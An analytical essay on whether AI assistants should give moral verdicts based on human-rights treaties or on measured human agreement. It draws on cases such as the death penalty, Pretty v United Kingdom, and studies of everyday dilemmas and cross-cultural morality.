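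| Instruments leave the question open | May I tell a friend's secret to get a laugh? | May I stop speaking to my mother? |

Slavery is an easy case today, but agreement on it is recent. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981, so some governments still allowed it when the Universal Declaration banned it in 1948.

Suppose a man who has failed his driving test six times tells only one friend, who turns the secret into a funny story at a party. Almost everyone would think the friend behaved badly, although this is a guess from ordinary experience, not a survey result. The right to privacy at most identifies the interest at stake, since no treaty requires states to forbid this kind of gossip.

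People would disagree much more about the mother. If she criticises her daughter's weight and husband at every visit, some would tell the daughter that she has put up with enough, and others that she owes patience to the person who raised her. The Declaration and the two Covenants give the mother no claim to her daughter's company.

### The death penalty

Article 6 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone against arbitrary deprivation of life, but it allows the death penalty in countries that have not abolished it. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) limits executions in these countries to the most serious crimes, subject to strict conditions. The Committee counts only intentional killing as serious enough, which rules out executing people for drug smuggling. A death sentence after an unfair trial violates the Covenant whatever the crime.

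The Second Optional Protocol to the Covenant, from 1989, goes further by requiring states that join it to stop all executions and abolish the death penalty. They can make an exception only for the most serious military crimes committed in wartime. About 90 states have joined.

Germany has joined and Japan has not. So if users ask whether their country should execute murderers, the instruments settle the question for someone in Berlin but only limit the answers for someone in Osaka. The moral arguments are the same in both cities. Opponents point out that courts sometimes convict innocent people and that nobody can reverse an execution. Supporters reply that some murders deserve death and that a lesser punishment undervalues the victim. An assistant that took its verdicts from treaties would still answer the two users differently.

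The Committee's reasoning about force seems to support opponents of the death penalty. The Committee holds that intentional killing is permissible only if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and a prisoner in a cell seldom poses one. The Covenant allows the death penalty only because its drafters provided for it.

Governments remain divided. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on executions by 130 votes to 32, with 22 abstentions.

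### Assisted dying

Diane Pretty had motor neurone disease, which is incurable, and wanted her husband's help to end her life before it reached its final stage. Suicide was legal in England, but anyone who helped could go to prison for up to 14 years. The Director of Public Prosecutions refused to promise not to prosecute her husband. She lost in the British courts and took her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

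Diane Pretty argued that the right to life includes a right to choose whether to go on living. If it didn't, she said, countries that allowed assisted suicide would be violating it. The British government replied that a right to die is the opposite of a right to life. According to CASCAIDr's *Pretty v United Kingdom (Application no. 2346/02, 24 July 2002)* (2017), the Court was not persuaded that the right to life includes a right to choose death.

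Pretty also argued that the law discriminated against disabled people, since an able-bodied person could commit suicide without help and she could not. The British judges had answered that the law gave nobody a right to commit suicide, so it had not denied her a right that others had. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it does little to answer her complaint that the ban affected her more than other people.

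Pretty's best argument relied on the right to private life. Lord Hope, one of the British judges, had accepted that how she chose to spend her last moments was part of how she lived, but he did not think this obliged the state to help her die. *Death Dignity and Discrimination* reports that the European Court of Human Rights found only this right to be at issue, and held that the interference with it was necessary to protect the rights of others. The worry was that elderly or sick people might feel pressured to ask for death. The Court's *Chamber Judgment in the Case of Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002) lists no violation of any of the five articles she relied on.

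Campaigners on both sides had appealed to human rights in the case. The Voluntary Euthanasia Society argued that forcing someone to die slowly and in distress was inhuman treatment. The Catholic bishops of England and Wales cited the Universal Declaration's article on dignity to support the ban.

The judgment let Britain keep its ban but did not require other countries to have one. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the Court accepted that a state may permit euthanasia if it provides adequate safeguards, and in *Karsai v. Hungary* (2024), it again upheld a ban. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar position. It asks states to take measures to prevent suicide, but any state that lets doctors help suffering adults die must have robust safeguards to verify that the patient's decision is free, informed, explicit and unambiguous.

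The instruments rule out assisted dying without safeguards, but they let states either ban it or allow it under regulation. Foltzenlogel, in *General Comment on the Right to Life*, objects that letting states legalise assisted suicide goes against the letter and spirit of the 1966 Covenant. The Covenant's wording is less clear than that, because Article 6 prohibits "arbitrary" deprivation of life and does not mention patients who ask to die.

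Foltzenlogel makes the same objection to the Committee's position on abortion, which leaves states less choice. Under *General comment No. 36*, states must provide access to abortion where the woman's life or health is at risk, or where continuing the pregnancy would cause her substantial pain or suffering, most notably after rape or incest. They should not punish women for having abortions. An assistant that treated the Committee's reading as final would have to take a side in part of the abortion debate, a subject on which Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions to itself.

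It is unclear how often people ask assistants about such matters, because no published count seems to give the share of public moral questions. Anthropic's guidance study left out general questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", although it could have counted a personal one, such as a daughter asking whether to go with her father to an assisted-dying clinic in Switzerland.

### Do people agree on the instruments themselves?

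The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Six communist members abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, which objected to the freedom to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was introducing apartheid. It is impressive that no country voted against it, but the UN had only 58 members at the time, and colonial powers still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia.

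The American Anthropological Association had objected before the vote. In a 1947 statement, its executive board asked how a declaration could apply to everyone without simply expressing the values of Western Europe and America. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) quotes the board's claim that one society may consider antisocial what another considers a human right.

That claim could be true without counting against the Declaration. South Africa's government disagreed with other governments about racial equality, and it was wrong. The board's objection is stronger as a warning about who writes the list, since people from one part of the world can easily mistake their customs for universal rights. The Association adopted a declaration in support of human rights in 1999.

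Reservations to the 1979 convention on discrimination against women show more precisely where governments disagree. A state that makes a reservation joins a treaty but declines to be bound by part of it. Many of the reservations to this convention concern Article 16, on equality in marriage and the family, or Article 2, on the general duty to end discrimination. Saudi Arabia's reservation covers any part of the convention that conflicts with Islamic law. Other governments have objected that reservations this broad defeat the purpose of joining.

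Defenders of the instruments reply that states have widely accepted them since 1948. More than 170 have joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 189 have joined the convention on women, and every UN member except the United States has joined the convention on children. Many former colonies wrote rights from the Declaration into their constitutions after independence. At a 1993 conference in Vienna, 171 states agreed that the universal nature of human rights was "beyond question". Some governments have also withdrawn reservations. Tunisia, for example, withdrew several of its reservations to the convention on women in 2014.

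Ratification is good evidence that governments accept the instruments as a common standard, but weaker evidence of what people believe. A government can join a treaty to please its allies and then ignore it. Reservations have the same limitation, because a government may reject equality in marriage without consulting the country's women. Still, the large number of reservations about the family seems significant. Governments that accept a ban on torture may still refuse to be bound by treaty rules on how spouses share authority, and many of the questions people ask assistants are about their families.

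### Agreement on everyday dilemmas

Researchers can measure agreement directly on questions that the instruments leave open. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 22,451 dilemmas posted on the "Am I the Asshole?" forum between July and December 2024. In one, the poster had two children and did not want to pay for a brother's graduate school, despite being able to afford it.

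The researchers kept every commenter's verdict, not just the winning one. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each dilemma in neutral terms so that models could not recall the original thread, and discarded any version that the model still classified as a forum post. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They gave each dilemma a consensus score that runs from 0.5 if commenters split evenly to 1.0 if they all agree.

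The paper places 323 of the dilemmas, or a fifth, in the band with the highest agreement, from 0.9 to 1.0. The other four bands contain 323 or 324 dilemmas each. Agreement is unlikely to divide so evenly on its own, so the researchers may have ranked the dilemmas and cut the list into fifths, in which case the boundaries between the bands are only approximate. The one-fifth share is therefore probably not a measure of how often people agree about everyday dilemmas. Still, the users of one English-language forum, at least, agree strongly on some questions that no treaty addresses.

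Russo and colleagues then asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. OpenAI's models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. The models matched people well where people largely agreed, but on the dilemmas where people were most divided, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported that when a model settled on a single verdict in these cases, that verdict was usually "acceptable".

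Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured the gap. A model that always gives the majority's verdict is five points off when 95% of people accept what the poster did, and 45 points off when 55% do. The gap grows as agreement falls, even though the model never contradicts the majority. Giving the same verdict each time does not obviously make a model a bad adviser, since nobody would expect a human friend's verdict to change each time.

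Unlike a friend, an assistant advises millions of people, so if it sides with a 55% majority every time, its users will rarely hear what the other 45% think. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models tended to give a single recommendation about which patient should receive a transplant, even where people persistently disagreed. Training a model on a small number of human decisions made it express more indecision, but still not in the same cases as people.

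The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35%. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values drawn from what people had written about similar topics, the overall gap in verdicts fell to 8 points, from 22 for a panel of models.

The paper also tested single replies that combined several perspectives. A hundred people each compared five pairs of replies. They rated the combined replies better at reflecting a range of views, but preferred them overall only 51.6% of the time. The paper treats this preference as statistically significant, but a split of about 258 to 242 could easily arise by chance. People may value hearing other views less than researchers do, at least when reading about someone else's problem.

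The models sometimes disagreed with verdicts that nearly all commenters shared. On the original forum posts, they matched the commenters well when more than 90% supported the poster, but much less well when more than 90% blamed the poster. This difference almost disappeared after the neutral retelling. People who consult an assistant tell the story in their own words, so an assistant may miss a widely shared verdict when the user is at fault. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

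### Shared rules and hard cases

Forum users are mostly from similar societies, so their agreement might not be shared elsewhere. Curry and colleagues looked for wider agreement in ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of how a people lives. They think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

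To test this, they searched an archive covering 60 societies around the world, including the Maasai, the Iroquois and Highland Scots. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs on moral matters and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 |
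|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

The researchers found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Other passages showed the Chuuk also valued respect for property.

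The count for fairness is low because the archive often had no relevant passage, and because the researchers counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. They found plenty of praise for sharing in general but left it out, because they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with family, friends or strangers. The low count therefore does not mean that 51 societies rejected fairness.

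The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Coders could record approval whenever a passage merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", phrases that already sound like praise. The ethnographers also described whole societies, so they may have missed individuals who disagreed. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such views are outliers. Even so, a clear counterexample could have appeared in any of the 60 societies, and the researchers found no society that condemned any of the seven.

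There is also some evidence of agreement on more specific wrongs. In a supplement to the paper, Curry and colleagues cite a survey from the 1970s in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how far to tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them.

Agreement on a general rule often doesn't settle a hard case. In another comment on the paper, the philosopher David Wong contrasts Confucius with Xunzi, a later Confucian. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should do what is right when that conflicts with following his father. Both valued family and justice. A user who discovers that her father is claiming a benefit he isn't entitled to faces the same choice, and knowing that 47 societies approve of helping one's family would not help her much in deciding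 whether to report him.

The rules also conflict with each other. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, and in half of them the conflict was between family and group. They could not measure how societies resolved such conflicts, but their impression was that some societies put family first and others the group.

Even a single rule can be understood in different ways. In an experiment described in a comment by Smith and Kurzban, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other preferred an equal split as the fairer one. Couples who argue about how to split the rent have the same problem.

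Property is the most widely shared rule in the table, and also the clearest example of why relying on such rules is risky. The societies differed in who could own what, and according to Curry and colleagues, some allowed people to own other people, so a society could count as agreeing about property while practising slavery.

### Verdicts only on rights violations

Suppose an assistant gave a moral verdict only when someone had violated a human right. That rule would be stricter than OpenAI's, which also allows plain answers where there is no moral ambiguity. If the friend who told the driving-test story asked whether that was wrong, the assistant would only describe different attitudes to gossip. This neutral answer would give a false impression of what people think, and the friend could reasonably conclude that opinion was divided and that no apology was necessary.

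The same assistant would give firm verdicts on some questions that divide people. For example, it would tell parents not to smack their children, even where most parents do. That may well be right, since one purpose of rights is to protect people whom the majority would treat badly. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to withhold a verdict.

An assistant could not simply follow moral agreement either. Someone would have to decide whose agreement counts and how much is enough, and 90% of the voters on one forum may be a small minority of the world's people. Widely shared views can also be wrong, as many societies' views on slavery once were. But when no right is at stake, agreement is still useful evidence about whether conduct is acceptable, especially if it holds across different societies and includes the people the conduct would harm.

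An assistant can also separate the parts of a question that people agree on from the parts they don't. It could tell the woman who wants to stop speaking to her mother that most people would expect her to explain why, and to make sure her mother has help if she is frail. People are less likely to agree on whether she should keep visiting, so the assistant could give her the best reasons on each side and ask what she has already tried.
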